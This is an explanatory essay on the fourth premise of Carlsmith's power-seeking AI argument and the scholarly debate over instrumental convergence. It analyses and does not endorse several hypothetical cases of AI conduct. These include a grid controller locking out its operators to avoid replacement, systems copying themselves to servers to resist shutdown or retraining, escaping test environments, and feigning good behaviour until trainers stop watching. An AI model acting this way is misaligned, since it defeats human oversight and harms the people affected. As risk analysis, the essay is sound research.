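# From misaligned behavior to large-scale power-seeking: the fourth premise of the power-seeking AI argument

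## The fourth premise and its trillion-dollar threshold

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or otherwise permanently and drastically limits what humanity can become. Some people worry about governments or criminals using AI as a weapon. Others worry about the AI systems themselves. Money, computing power and influence are usually useful to a system that makes plans in pursuit of a goal. If its goal is not the one its designers intended, it may try to get these things against their wishes, and to keep them when people try to take them back.

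Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this worry about power-seeking systems into a chain of six premises, gave each a probability and multiplied the probabilities. Joseph Carlsmith released the report in April 2021 while working at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker. Opponents of the argument still start from his report. For example, Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats it as a leading formulation of the argument before trying to refute it.

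Carlsmith argues that this danger differs from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown because ordinary technological damage is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't resist the cleanup. An AI system that wanted to keep its power would work against the people trying to remove it, possibly with more skill than they had.

### The six premises

The argument runs to the year 2070, which Carlsmith chose so that he and many of his readers could expect to live to see how it turned out. By then, he argues:

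1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power could do for them (he calls these APS systems).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways if deployed than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy.
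4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways that together do more than a trillion dollars of damage, because of problems with their objectives.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss of power will be an existential catastrophe.

Every premise after the first is conditional on the ones before it. Anyone judging the fourth therefore has to estimate how likely the damage is, assuming that APS systems are feasible, that people badly want them, and that safe ones are much harder to make than tempting unsafe ones.

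In the chapter where he assigns probabilities, Carlsmith writes that some deployed APS systems will at some point be "exposed to inputs where they seek power in misaligned and high-impact ways". He gives the trillion-dollar figure in parentheses, after the word "say", so strictly it is an example of a high impact. He adds that he has not made any of the premises precise enough for a prediction market. But the dollar figure is the only part of the premise that anyone could check, so in practice it works as the threshold.

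### APS systems

APS stands for advanced, planning and strategically aware, and a system needs all three properties.

A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power to whoever does them very well. Carlsmith's examples include scientific research, engineering, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. The system doesn't have to be good at everything, and it can consist of many smaller systems working together. Carlsmith deliberately set this bar low, and says that some systems that meet it might not be very threatening even in large numbers. The first three premises could therefore all be true of systems too weak to do the trillion dollars of damage specified in the fourth.

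Agentic planning means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. AlphaGo, the program that learned to beat the best human players at the board game Go, plans in this sense, but a thermostat does not. A language model that writes a business plan on request doesn't either, unless it chooses what to write in order to advance some objective of its own.

A system has strategic awareness if it can represent, with reasonable accuracy, the effects of gaining or keeping power over people and its surroundings, and if it uses that knowledge when it plans. As a rough test, Carlsmith asks whether the system could answer questions, about as well as a human, about what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

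### Misalignment, with and without power-seeking

Carlsmith defines misaligned behavior as unintended behavior that comes from problems with a system's objectives. Suppose a designer wants a system to make money on the stock market, and it loses money because it misjudged a share price. The loss was unintended but not misaligned, because the system was trying to do what the designer wanted and did it badly. Carlsmith's March 2022 talk, *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, makes the same distinction with an employee. Giving a bad presentation is a failure of competence, while cleverly stealing the firm's money is misalignment.

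Carlsmith uses "unintended" in a slightly unusual sense. If a company releases a system that it thinks is likely to make some unwanted grab for power, he still counts the grab as unintended. He concedes that this is not especially principled, but it helps because the fourth premise then covers reckless developers, who are a large part of the reason for believing it.

Misaligned behavior can do serious harm without any attempt to gain power. Carlsmith's example is an AI system in charge of an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply both town A and town B, but a flaw in its objectives leads it to send electricity only to town A during certain storms. This could badly harm town B, but the system has not tried to acquire anything, and nothing in the example suggests it would resist if engineers came to take it off the grid. If it broke into other computers to get more processing power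 for its calculations about town A, or fought the engineers' attempts to remove it, that would be misaligned power-seeking, which is an active effort to gain or keep power in ways the designers did not intend, arising from problems with the system's objectives.

The instrumental convergence hypothesis is meant to explain why flawed objectives would lead an agent to seek power. It holds that agents with very different goals tend to seek power because power helps with almost any goal. The definitions do not depend on this hypothesis, and they do not imply that all misaligned power-seeking is dangerous. For example, a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person has gained a kind of power that nobody intended, but the episode ends if the robot lets go when told to.

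The fourth premise depends mainly on the last definition. A system is practically PS-aligned (PS for power-seeking) if none of the inputs it actually gets will lead it into misaligned power-seeking. Inputs are the information that reaches the system through the channels its designers meant it to use. Carlsmith contrasts this with full PS-alignment, which requires good behavior on every physically possible input.

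Suppose a grid controller would hack into outside computers, but only during a kind of storm that comes once in two hundred years. The controller is practically PS-aligned if no such storm arrives while it is in service, but an identical copy in a region where the storm does hit is practically PS-misaligned. Practical PS-alignment depends on a system's circumstances as well as the system itself, so nobody can establish it by examining the software alone.

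### What the condition settles and what it leaves open

The third premise is only that safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive. It does not follow that anyone will deploy the unsafe ones. Carlsmith makes this point with aircraft. If nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would probably not fly, rather than die in crashes all the time.

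Deployment therefore falls under the fourth premise. The report has a separate chapter on deployment but no separate premise for it. Carlsmith is more explicit in the 2022 talk, where the fourth claim is that people will deploy misaligned systems and that those systems will then fail in high-impact ways. He counts a system as deployed once it leaves development and testing and gains some influence in the real world, even if people carry out its instructions for it. He calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system breaks out of a test environment and gains that influence by itself.

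Once a practically PS-misaligned system is in use, there is no further question about whether it will seek power. It will do so on at least one of the inputs it receives, because that is what the term means. What is left is scale. The chance of the fourth premise, given the first three, therefore breaks into two factors:

P(fourth premise) = P(someone deploys such a system) × P(the damage passes $1 trillion, if someone does)

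Carlsmith gives the whole premise a single probability, 65%, which many pairs of numbers could produce. Someone who thought deployment 90% likely would need to put the chance of trillion-dollar damage, given deployment, at about 72%. Someone who expected considerable caution and put deployment at 70% would need about 93%. These two people would agree on the premise's probability but disagree about how likely each part is. The first would want better ways to catch systems already in use, while the second would care mostly about keeping them out of use.

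The breakdown also shows which premise some common doubts apply to. A reader who thinks AI systems will not want power has a reason to assign the third premise a lower probability. Lowering the fourth for the same reason would count the doubt twice.

The premise describes systems that seek power, but its threshold measures the damage they cause, and an attempt to gain power can fail at once. Carlsmith describes a laboratory that notices an AI system trying to open a Bitcoin wallet and shuts it down. This is misaligned power-seeking, but it causes almost no damage. He contrasts it with a system that has hacked into an unknown number of computers around the world and copied itself onto them. He also warns that getting from an attempt at power to actual power, especially on a large scale, is not trivial.

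A trillion dollars of damage thus implies that some attempts have partly succeeded. The systems must have controlled something of value, such as bank accounts, servers or infrastructure, for long enough to do harm with it, even if they later lost it. Much of the damage might even come from stopping the systems. Carlsmith mentions that people might have to take an extreme measure, like shutting down the internet, to get rid of a system's back-up copies, and it seems natural to count the cost of that as damage the system caused. The fourth premise can be true even if humans win in the end at great expense, since whether they lose is the subject of the fifth premise.

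### Carlsmith's 65%

The main reason Carlsmith gives for a figure above one half is the condition itself. If people have strong incentives to build APS systems, and the tempting ones are mostly unsafe, then developers are probably already building systems that would seek power once released, and at least some of those developers will want to release them. He traces the remaining 35% to three considerations:

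- He expects a good number of warning shots, meaning earlier and smaller incidents that people notice and correct, so the premise requires that the response to them was inadequate.
- The systems might have short time horizons or limited capabilities, which would limit the damage.
- Failures that cost trillions are major mistakes, and companies, regulators and others have strong incentives to avoid them.

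He weighs these against the number of actors involved, some of whom will be careless. He is pessimistic about international coordination, citing climate change as a comparison, and notes that the greatest harms from a failure would fall on the distant future, so no actor would count them among its own losses. He expects the less responsible actors to use APS systems first and the others to feel pressure to follow.

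The 65% is a conditional probability, so quoting it alone makes Carlsmith sound much more alarmed than he was. The table gives his probability for each premise and the running product, which is the probability that the premise and all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Chance if the earlier premises are true | Chance that all premises so far are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems become feasible | 65% | 65% |
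| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones much harder than attractive unsafe ones | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. Nearly all of humanity disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

So in 2021 Carlsmith thought there was about a 14% chance that the first four premises would all hold by 2070. Much of the doubt was about whether APS systems would be feasible at all, and he invited readers with other forecasts to use their own number. If a reader is now certain of feasibility but keeps Carlsmith's other estimates, including the conditional 65% for the fourth premise, the chance rises to 21%.

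He did not regard any of this as firm. When he used low and high estimates for all six premises, their product ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

An appendix to the report shows that the trillion-dollar threshold does not matter very much to the argument as a whole. There Carlsmith compresses the six premises into three, one of which goes straight from the difficulty of alignment to existential catastrophe with no damage threshold. He gives that step a probability of 20%. The corresponding premises in the longer version, the fourth to the sixth, multiply to about 25%. The threshold is still useful because it lets people say how far they expect things to go between the release of a bad system and the loss of human control.

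### How much a trillion dollars is

The trillion-dollar threshold is in 2021 dollars. With inflation at 3% a year, losses in 2041 would have to exceed about $1.8 trillion in that year's dollars.

For comparison, Carlsmith cites Hurricane Katrina in 2005, which cost about $160 billion in 2021 dollars, and the Chernobyl accident in 1986, which cost about $770 billion. He also uses an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers that Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. The trillion-dollar threshold is about six times the cost of Katrina, one and a third times that of Chernobyl, and a sixteenth of what the pandemic cost the United States. That is very large for an industrial accident but modest for a global catastrophe.

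The premise does not define "damage". The Covid-19 estimate assigns a dollar value to lost lives as well as lost output. If deaths count this way, at $10 million each, 100,000 deaths would reach the threshold without any property damage, but if only economic losses count, a disaster could kill a great many people and still fall below it.

The word "collectively" matters at least as much, because no single system or event has to cause all the damage. Two hypothetical cases show how differently that damage could come about.

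In the first, thousands of companies use APS systems to handle purchasing and finance. Now and then one of these systems diverts some money, rents servers with it and copies itself there, so that nobody can retrain it or switch it off. An incident costs $500 million on average, including the theft, the interruption to business and the cleanup, and there are 200 a year. That comes to $100 billion a year, so the total passes $1 trillion soon after the tenth year. The average incident costs about a three-hundredth as much as Hurricane Katrina. The yearly cost is about 0.1% of the world's output, which businesses and insurers might well learn to live with. The premise covers the whole period to 2070, so damage that accumulates slowly counts in full.

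The second case needs only one system. An APS system with flawed objectives runs the grid of a country that produces $18 trillion of goods and services a year, or about $50 billion a day. When the operators try to replace it, it locks them out of the control software so that it can keep running the grid its own way. They need six weeks to regain control. Half of the country's output stops during that time, and the loss is a little over $1 trillion. This counts as misaligned power-seeking because the harm comes from the system's effort to keep power it already had.

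Both cases make the fourth premise true, but they should lead an observer to different expectations about the fifth. Carlsmith writes that once damage has reached this level "things are looking dire", and gives a 40% chance that humanity is then disempowered. His assessment fits the seized grid better than it fits ten years of costly fraud in which humans defeated the machine two thousand times. Carlsmith does not say which case to imagine, but someone who imagines damage adding up slowly should give a higher probability to the fourth premise and a lower one to the fifth than someone who imagines a single great disaster.

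### Harm that does not count, and power that does no harm

The premise excludes much of the damage that AI could do, however large. Human misuse is the clearest case. If a gang uses an APS system to extort money from hospitals, and the system obeys, the harm comes from the gang's objectives. Carlsmith leaves out of his total any scenario that is mainly about AI giving power to the wrong people. Accidents are also excluded, such as a trading system losing a trillion dollars because of a mistaken forecast, which would be a failure of competence. A grid controller that cut off electricity to town B, or to a hundred such towns, wouldn't count either if it wasn't trying to gain or keep power.

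In real incidents these categories would be hard to tell apart. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to tell whether unintended behavior comes from a system's objectives or from something else, and he doubts that the distinction will always be clear. Suppose a company tells its system to raise revenue by any means, and the system breaks into a competitor's servers. The company could say that the system misunderstood the instruction, and the competitor could dispute that. Carlsmith's working assumption is that lying, stealing and resisting shutdown are generally unintended, so the break-in would fall under the premise unless someone could show that the company wanted it. Even after several trillion dollars of losses from AI, informed people could still disagree about whether the fourth premise had come true.

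Damage is also only an indirect sign of power, so the measure misses any power an AI system gains without causing damage. This is probably a more serious problem for the argument than the difficulty of sorting incidents. Carlsmith notes that a misaligned system might rely heavily on peaceful means, such as selling valuable goods and services. It could earn money honestly, invest it, pay people to work for it and make itself hard to do without. Such a system might hold far more power than the one that seized the grid for six weeks. Yet its customers would be better off, at least for a while, and nobody would report a loss. Read strictly, the fourth premise would then be false even while the fifth was becoming true.

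There are two partial answers to this. The trillion dollars is only an example of high impact, so a generous reader could also count a large peaceful gain in power. And Carlsmith describes the product of his six premises' probabilities as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen without all of them being true. He would add a percentage point or two to the total for power-seeking scenarios that do not strictly fit, though he calls this adjustment unprincipled. Neither answer helps anyone estimating the probability of the premise as written, who still has to decide whether a peaceful gain in power counts. That decision could change the estimate a good deal.

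### Later revisions

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report saying that his overall estimate had risen from about 5% to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the separate premises. Even if he had become certain of the fourth premise and changed nothing else, the product of the probabilities would have risen only to about 8%, so at least some of the increase must have come from other premises, and all of it may have.

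The following year, Carlsmith (2023), in *[Linkpost] Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, announced a version less than half as long. It was to appear as a chapter in a collection edited by Jacob Barrett, Hilary Greaves and David Thorstad, who disputes Carlsmith's argument. Oxford University Press published the collection, *Essays on Longtermism*, in September 2025. In the conclusion quoted in the announcement, Carlsmith still puts the overall risk at "greater than 10%". He calls it plausible that people will deploy power-seeking systems "to catastrophic effect", but gives no separate percentage for that step there.

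The premise seems unchanged in the shortened 2025 chapter. Thorstad, who takes his list of premises directly from that chapter, gives the fourth as the claim that some misaligned systems will "seek power over humans in high-impact ways", the same wording as in the abstract of the 2021 report. He notes that Carlsmith still makes each premise conditional on the previous ones, and the definition of misaligned behavior he quotes matches the report's. His list includes no damage figure or probabilities, so the 2021 report remains the source to use for both the trillion-dollar threshold and the 65%.

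## Why a misaligned system might seek power

The third premise doesn't specify how strongly an unsafe APS system would seek power or how much power it would seek. A system that rents one extra server without permission and one that tries to take over a country's banks are both practically PS-misaligned, but only the attempt on the banks could by itself do damage on the scale the fourth premise describes.

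The claim that a misaligned system would seek power could mean any of three things. The weakest is that the system would seek power in at least one possible situation. A stronger claim is that it would do so in situations it encounters after deployment. The strongest is that it would seek large-scale power, in ways that seriously harm people.

### From a flawed goal to a grab for power

Carlsmith states the instrumental convergence hypothesis for APS systems. A system is not fully aligned if its objectives would cause it to misbehave on at least one physically possible input. If some of this misbehavior comes from planning toward a flawed objective, with an understanding of what power can do, Carlsmith writes that "in general and by default" we should expect the system to seek power in unintended ways on some possible input too.

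He suggests thinking of power as the number of options an agent has. This explains why power helps with almost any objective, since an agent that can reach more outcomes is more likely to find one it prefers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, following the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, listed several things that would help almost any agent in this way: staying in operation, keeping its current goals, becoming more capable, and acquiring technology and resources.

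The hypothesis licenses a prediction with three conditions. An observer should expect a system to seek power in a given circumstance, by default, if:

- the system would be planning there in pursuit of a flawed objective;
- power would promote that objective there; and
- the model of the world it plans with puts it in a position to recognize this.

The grid controller that favors town A can meet all three conditions. Suppose its objective is to keep town A supplied, whatever happens elsewhere, and its engineers are about to replace it with a version that treats both towns equally. It is planning how to keep town A supplied through the next storm, and it can only do that if it stays in charge. If its world model covers the engineers' intentions and the effect of changing their passwords, it has a reason to lock them out, even though nobody gave it a desire for power and it has no goal of harming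 town B. A controller that modeled only weather and voltages would fail the last condition, so the prediction of power-seeking would not apply to it.

Carlsmith cites an early example of the pattern, an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. Hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither team was rewarded for touching the blocks and ramps. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away first. The experiment shows that training can teach agents to take control of resources without directly rewarding it. It is weak evidence about misalignment, because the trainers were not trying to discourage this behavior, and Carlsmith concedes that it is unclear how much the agents were planning.

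Even if the hypothesis is true, it implies only that misaligned planners would seek power on some possible input, however unlikely. Predicting that deployed systems will seek power also requires assuming that they will receive such inputs, and predicting a trillion dollars of damage requires the further assumption that the power they seek is large.

### Training the tendency away

Developers will presumably penalize any power-seeking they observe, so training might produce systems that never consider it. The grid controller would still plan to favor town A, but its search would not include locking out the engineers. Carlsmith accepts that this is possible and says it would be great news if it proved easy, but it strikes him as "a delicate dance". The system would have to understand what power could do and use that understanding in its other planning, yet consistently overlook that power would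 serve its objective.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher whom Carlsmith's employer invited to review the report, thinks it may be fairly easy to train a system that can plan but does not seek power in harmful ways. His comments appear with Carlsmith's replies in Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. Garfinkel accepts that for the vast majority of possible objectives, the best plan would include harmful grabs for power, but he does not see why this should hold for the systems people actually train. A system could consider a plan to seize power and rate it very low, so it need not overlook such plans.

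He imagines trainers who penalize an AI system for anything that resembles violence and for walking through doors marked as fire exits. Violence comes up in many forms during training, so the system learns to avoid it in general. The training environment has only one fire exit, so the system learns to avoid only that door. In a new building it sometimes walks through fire exits, which is misaligned behavior, but it still hurts nobody.

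Carlsmith called this a useful type of example and partly conceded the point. He replied that a missing rule about doors is not the kind of flaw that gives a system a reason to seek power. His worry applies better to objectives that involve bringing about some outcome, such as learning as much science as possible. He also agreed that it might be better to ask directly how likely a system is to seek power than to approach the question through misalignment in general.

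Another of Garfinkel's examples is a toy car that can either leave its engine off or turn it on and travel at many different speeds. Almost every possible objective about the car's path favors turning the engine on, since only one path has the engine off. Yet a trainer who penalizes the car whenever the engine starts will soon teach it to leave the engine off. Adding a thousand more speeds would increase the share of objectives that favor turning the engine on, but it wouldn't make the training harder. The share of possible goals that favor power is thus a poor guide to how hard it is to train a system that doesn't seek power.

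A real APS system is much more complicated than a toy car, and its trainers may misjudge what it is doing. Garfinkel still thinks they would have to misjudge very badly, for a long time, to turn a helpful assistant into a competent conqueror, because the system would first make clumsy attempts at conquest that people would notice and penalize. He compares the outcome to exploding pants, which are easy to make by pouring gunpowder into the pockets but which no sensible way of manufacturing pants would produce by accident.

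Carlsmith replies that trainers reward the behavior they see, whatever reasoning produced it. Suppose a system trained to do science comes to want knowledge by any means. It might realize that if it harmed people for knowledge now, trainers would correct it, but that later they would not, and so behave well until then. The reward for good behavior would then reinforce the bad reasoning behind it. He adds that a system trained not to kill might settle on a close substitute, such as freezing people. Trainers also cannot penalize everything that looks like power-seeking, because a useful system has to keep running and gather information.

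Much of the case that power-seeking would survive training depends on this reply. Carlsmith admits that it is a fairly specific story, and says he would feel a lot better if he knew that such deceptive good behavior would never occur. The usefulness of power gives a system a motive to deceive only if training first produces an objective that power would serve. Tests on real models can partly answer whether it does.

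### The comparison with people

People make plans and understand power, but most do not try to take over the world. Carlsmith quotes a passage in which the psychologist Steven Pinker denies that intelligent agents must turn into "ruthless conquistadors" and offers women as a counterexample. Carlsmith also cites the programmer Maciej Ceglowski, who made a similar argument using the example of a brilliant but unambitious roommate.

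Carlsmith argues that people's restraint in seeking power depends on their circumstances. Most people are about as capable as their peers, they face laws and social pressure, and they care about ethical rules that many ways of gaining power would break. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, because it takes great effort and is unlikely to succeed, but most would walk across the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. A very capable AI system might be able to gain many kinds of power with no more effort than that.

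The check example shows less than it seems to, because picking up the check harms nobody. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Making the robbery easier wouldn't change that. Together the two cases suggest that people take power when it is easy to get and violates little that they care about. Applying this to an AI system requires knowing what the system cares about, which was the point in dispute.

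A related objection is that evolution made people ambitious and AI systems will have no such history. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and Pinker have made versions of this argument. Carlsmith replies that his argument starts from the fact that power is useful to anything that pursues a goal, and infers nothing about machines from human ambition. He gives more weight to the point that developers can deliberately train systems not to seek power, whereas nothing steered human evolution toward restraint.

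Garfinkel thinks the report gives far too little weight to the difference between human evolution and AI training. He recalls high-end estimates of past violent death, which imply that people who passed on their genes may have committed an average of about 0.25 murders each. Training would virtually never reward an AI system for murder, and might regularly reward it for letting people switch it off. He adds that most people, despite this violent history, reject some acts whatever they might gain. He finds it easy to imagine training that makes AI systems react the same way to many kinds of power-seeking. If he is right, human ambition is poor evidence that AI systems will be ambitious, and the fact that people have scruples is mildly encouraging evidence that training can work.

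### Doubts about "objectives"

The three-part prediction begins with an objective, and Garfinkel suspects that this word is misleading. He describes a couch potato who plays video games at home, runs errands, sometimes sees friends, and thinks about going to the gym but stays in. This person makes plans and understands power, yet nobody expects a slight change in their tastes to produce a dictator. If we picture the couch potato as a bundle of objectives, each pursued with full force, that life looks almost impossible to design. It would be like strapping thousands of powerful rockets to an object so precisely that it barely moves, when one misplaced rocket would send it flying. Garfinkel prefers to discuss a system's behavior and the processes that shape it, because he thinks talk of objectives makes harmless behavior look more fragile than it is.

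Carlsmith replied that a couch potato would do a few jumping jacks for a billion dollars. He added that the real task is to build something as harmless as a couch potato that also outperforms people at science, hacking and persuasion, and that mild preferences may have drastic effects in a system that capable. But he conceded that people who are very good at science can be like couch potatoes in many respects, so it isn't hard to imagine scientific ability growing without much growth in the desire for power.

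The report already identifies this part of the argument as one of the places where its abstractions are most likely to mislead. For example, someone might use a strict notion of planning to predict power-seeking and a looser one to argue that all useful AI systems will be planners. Carlsmith suggests a way to make the argument without referring to objectives. If a system brings about some result in a wide range of complex circumstances, and we expect that behavior to carry over to a new circumstance where power would help bring about the result, we should expect the system to seek power there.

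This version avoids the disputed word, but the difficulty is now its assumption that the behavior will carry over. If developers trained the system to get the result without visible power-seeking, that restraint might carry over too. Carlsmith accepts that this weakens the prediction.

### Useful things and things worth pursuing

In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom says that certain things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow rejects this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, he says, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what the agent must give up for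 it, the odds of success and the alternatives. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would fail if it stopped to hoard resources.

Gallow also warns against making it true by definition that power is useful. If "power" means the ability to get what you want without giving anything up, then power is certainly useful, but so are trivial things such as birthday candles if you give up nothing to have them. He instead imagines an agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices it is more likely to make than chance would suggest. He finds three biases: toward leaving less to chance, toward keeping its present desires, and toward having more choices later. He finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence.

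Other philosophers question even these foundations. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author dispute the bias toward keeping present desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, contends that arguments like Bostrom's first need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

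Thorstad builds on the same gap in his 2026 paper, where he separates three theses:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things would make agents more likely to achieve their goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, with existentially catastrophic results.

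Many writers argue for Goal Realization and then assume Goal Pursuit. Thorstad holds that the argument for existential catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which is much stronger than either. He notes that most people want to be paid, but far fewer would rob a bank, and hardly anyone seeks total control over humanity. This is partly because they would probably fail, but also because most people find the prospect unappealing.

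### Thorstad's critique of the argument from misalignment

The most common informal defense of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is that people will deploy many misaligned systems, and that such systems would be likely to pursue things like power to a catastrophic degree. Thorstad thinks "misaligned" is too broad a term for this argument to work, since it would apply even to a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea. To threaten humanity, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that getting an achievable amount of it would outweigh the harm. He examines three reasons for expecting flaws that large.

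First, developers may reward the wrong thing. An agent rewarded for seeing few dry tomatoes put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumors so that it can run more trials. Thorstad replies that such stories are convincing only if a system receives its goal as a crude formula and understands nothing else about what people want. When he put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, it rejected the idea on moral grounds.

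Goals may also fail to generalize from training to new situations. An agent that had learned to open chests with keys kept collecting keys and ignored the chests in a world with plenty of keys. Thorstad answers that this was a very simple system, and that such errors become rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and train on more varied data.

The last reason is that developers may fail to detect bad goals, especially if a system has an incentive to hide them. Thorstad grants that some flaws will escape detection, but he denies that any known example is nearly as large as the argument requires.

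GPT-4o's answer is the weakest part of Thorstad's case. Carlsmith distinguishes between understanding what people want and pursuing it for its own sake, and he expects capable systems to understand it whether or not they are aligned. The answer shows moral understanding, but a system hiding its goals would have said the same thing. Thorstad observes that a system bent on disempowering people would be unlikely to tell them. His demand for evidence about the size of the flaws is harder to meet, because the usefulness of power does not imply that an AI system will care so little about people that it would disempower them to get it.

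### What the theorems prove

Some researchers have tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. The best-known result comes from Alexander Turner and colleagues, who in 2021 modeled an agent moving between a finite number of states and collecting a reward in each. They measured how much power a state *s* gives the agent roughly as follows:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

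Here V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent could collect from *s* onward. Subtracting R(*s*), the reward for *s* itself, leaves only future reward. The average is over the different reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite.

Turner and colleagues then compared situations by shuffling rewards between states. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two places where it can stay, and it cares only about where it ends up. The three outcomes are worth 3, 2 and 1 to it, in some order. Shutting down is best in two of the six possible orders, and entering the room is best in the other four. If the room had nine places and the ten outcomes all had different values, shutting down would be best in one assignment out of ten.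 They proved more generally that keeping more options open is at least as likely to be the best choice as closing them off. Because their model treats shutdown as a state with no exit, avoiding it is best under most shufflings.

Thorstad does not dispute the proof, but he objects that it covers only keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. They also define power as being well placed to achieve whatever one's goals are, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek power in their sense.

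To test the counting method, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that entering it is the best choice under most shufflings. If real agents would enter, developers have an easy way to contain them. But if they would treat Dreamland's many similar states as one, then counting states is not a good way to predict how they would respond to shutdown.

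His last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, regardless of what most shufflings of those values would favor. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these acts would favor a crime, and adding more possible crimes would make that majority larger, but this does not make a decent person any more likely to commit one. Garfinkel's toy car example illustrates the same point about training. To connect the theorem to real systems, one would have to show that ordinary variation in how developers train them works something like a random shuffle. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later suggested that most reward settings would train power-seeking goals into advanced systems, but called this speculation.

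An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, divides the universe into regions and lets an agent move resources between them. Suppose nothing that happens in a particular region can matter to the agent by more than an amount *c*. If the agent could gain more than *c* elsewhere by draining that region, every optimal plan takes resources out of it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that the agent's concern for each region is an input to the model. If developers made the agent care a great deal about the region where people live, it would prefer to move resources toward them. He also finds it odd to model an agent as wise enough to overpower humanity but too simple to represent any reason against doing so.

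In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney responds to Gallow and to Thorstad's 2024 paper, and defends part of the thesis. His model assumes less about an agent's goals and surroundings than the earlier theorems do. He defines an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one choice leaves open every distribution that an alternative would, plus at least a little more in every direction, any agent that maximizes expected utility and isn't indifferent between all outcomes will choose it over the alternative. Under some looser ways of comparing power, an agent with random goals is still more likely than not to choose the more powerful position.

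But Tarsney also proves that many positions cannot be ranked without knowing something about the agent's goals. For example, suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and has two options. The first option lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to a half, with a sixth for each of the rest. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two agents. The first agent values three outcomes at 1 and the other at 0, so it mainly wants to avoid a single disaster. The second values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0.

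| | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome to a half |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with one bad outcome | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent with one good outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agents choose differently, and no sense of "more power" would predict both choices. Tarsney concludes that the thesis contains some truth but may not predict much. He adds that his paper does not show that the goals of real AI systems are anything like random.

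### How much power a system would go after

Instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents that could gain something close to absolute power. An agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would be in almost the best possible position to achieve its goals, whatever they were. Tarsney therefore expects most expected utility maximizers to be tempted to seek such a position, unless doing so has very large downsides or they can already expect a very good outcome without it. He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world more like today's, where even the most powerful fall far short of total control and pursuing power is risky. A system's motive for a large attempt to gain power thus depends partly on its chance of success, so we can't estimate that motive from its goals alone.

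In a reply to critics of their paper *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider whether AI systems might want power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity. One critic, Rory Svarc, had pointed out that states seek power without obliterating all their rivals. They are sympathetic, but reply that deterrence stops states from destroying each other, and that it requires rivals of roughly comparable strength. They also think a desire for survival or power would be more likely to end in catastrophe if people treated AI systems harshly, by constantly destroying and replacing them, taking the products of their work and frustrating most of their goals. They think this should take a few percentage points off the chance of successful alignment, which is a much smaller claim than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

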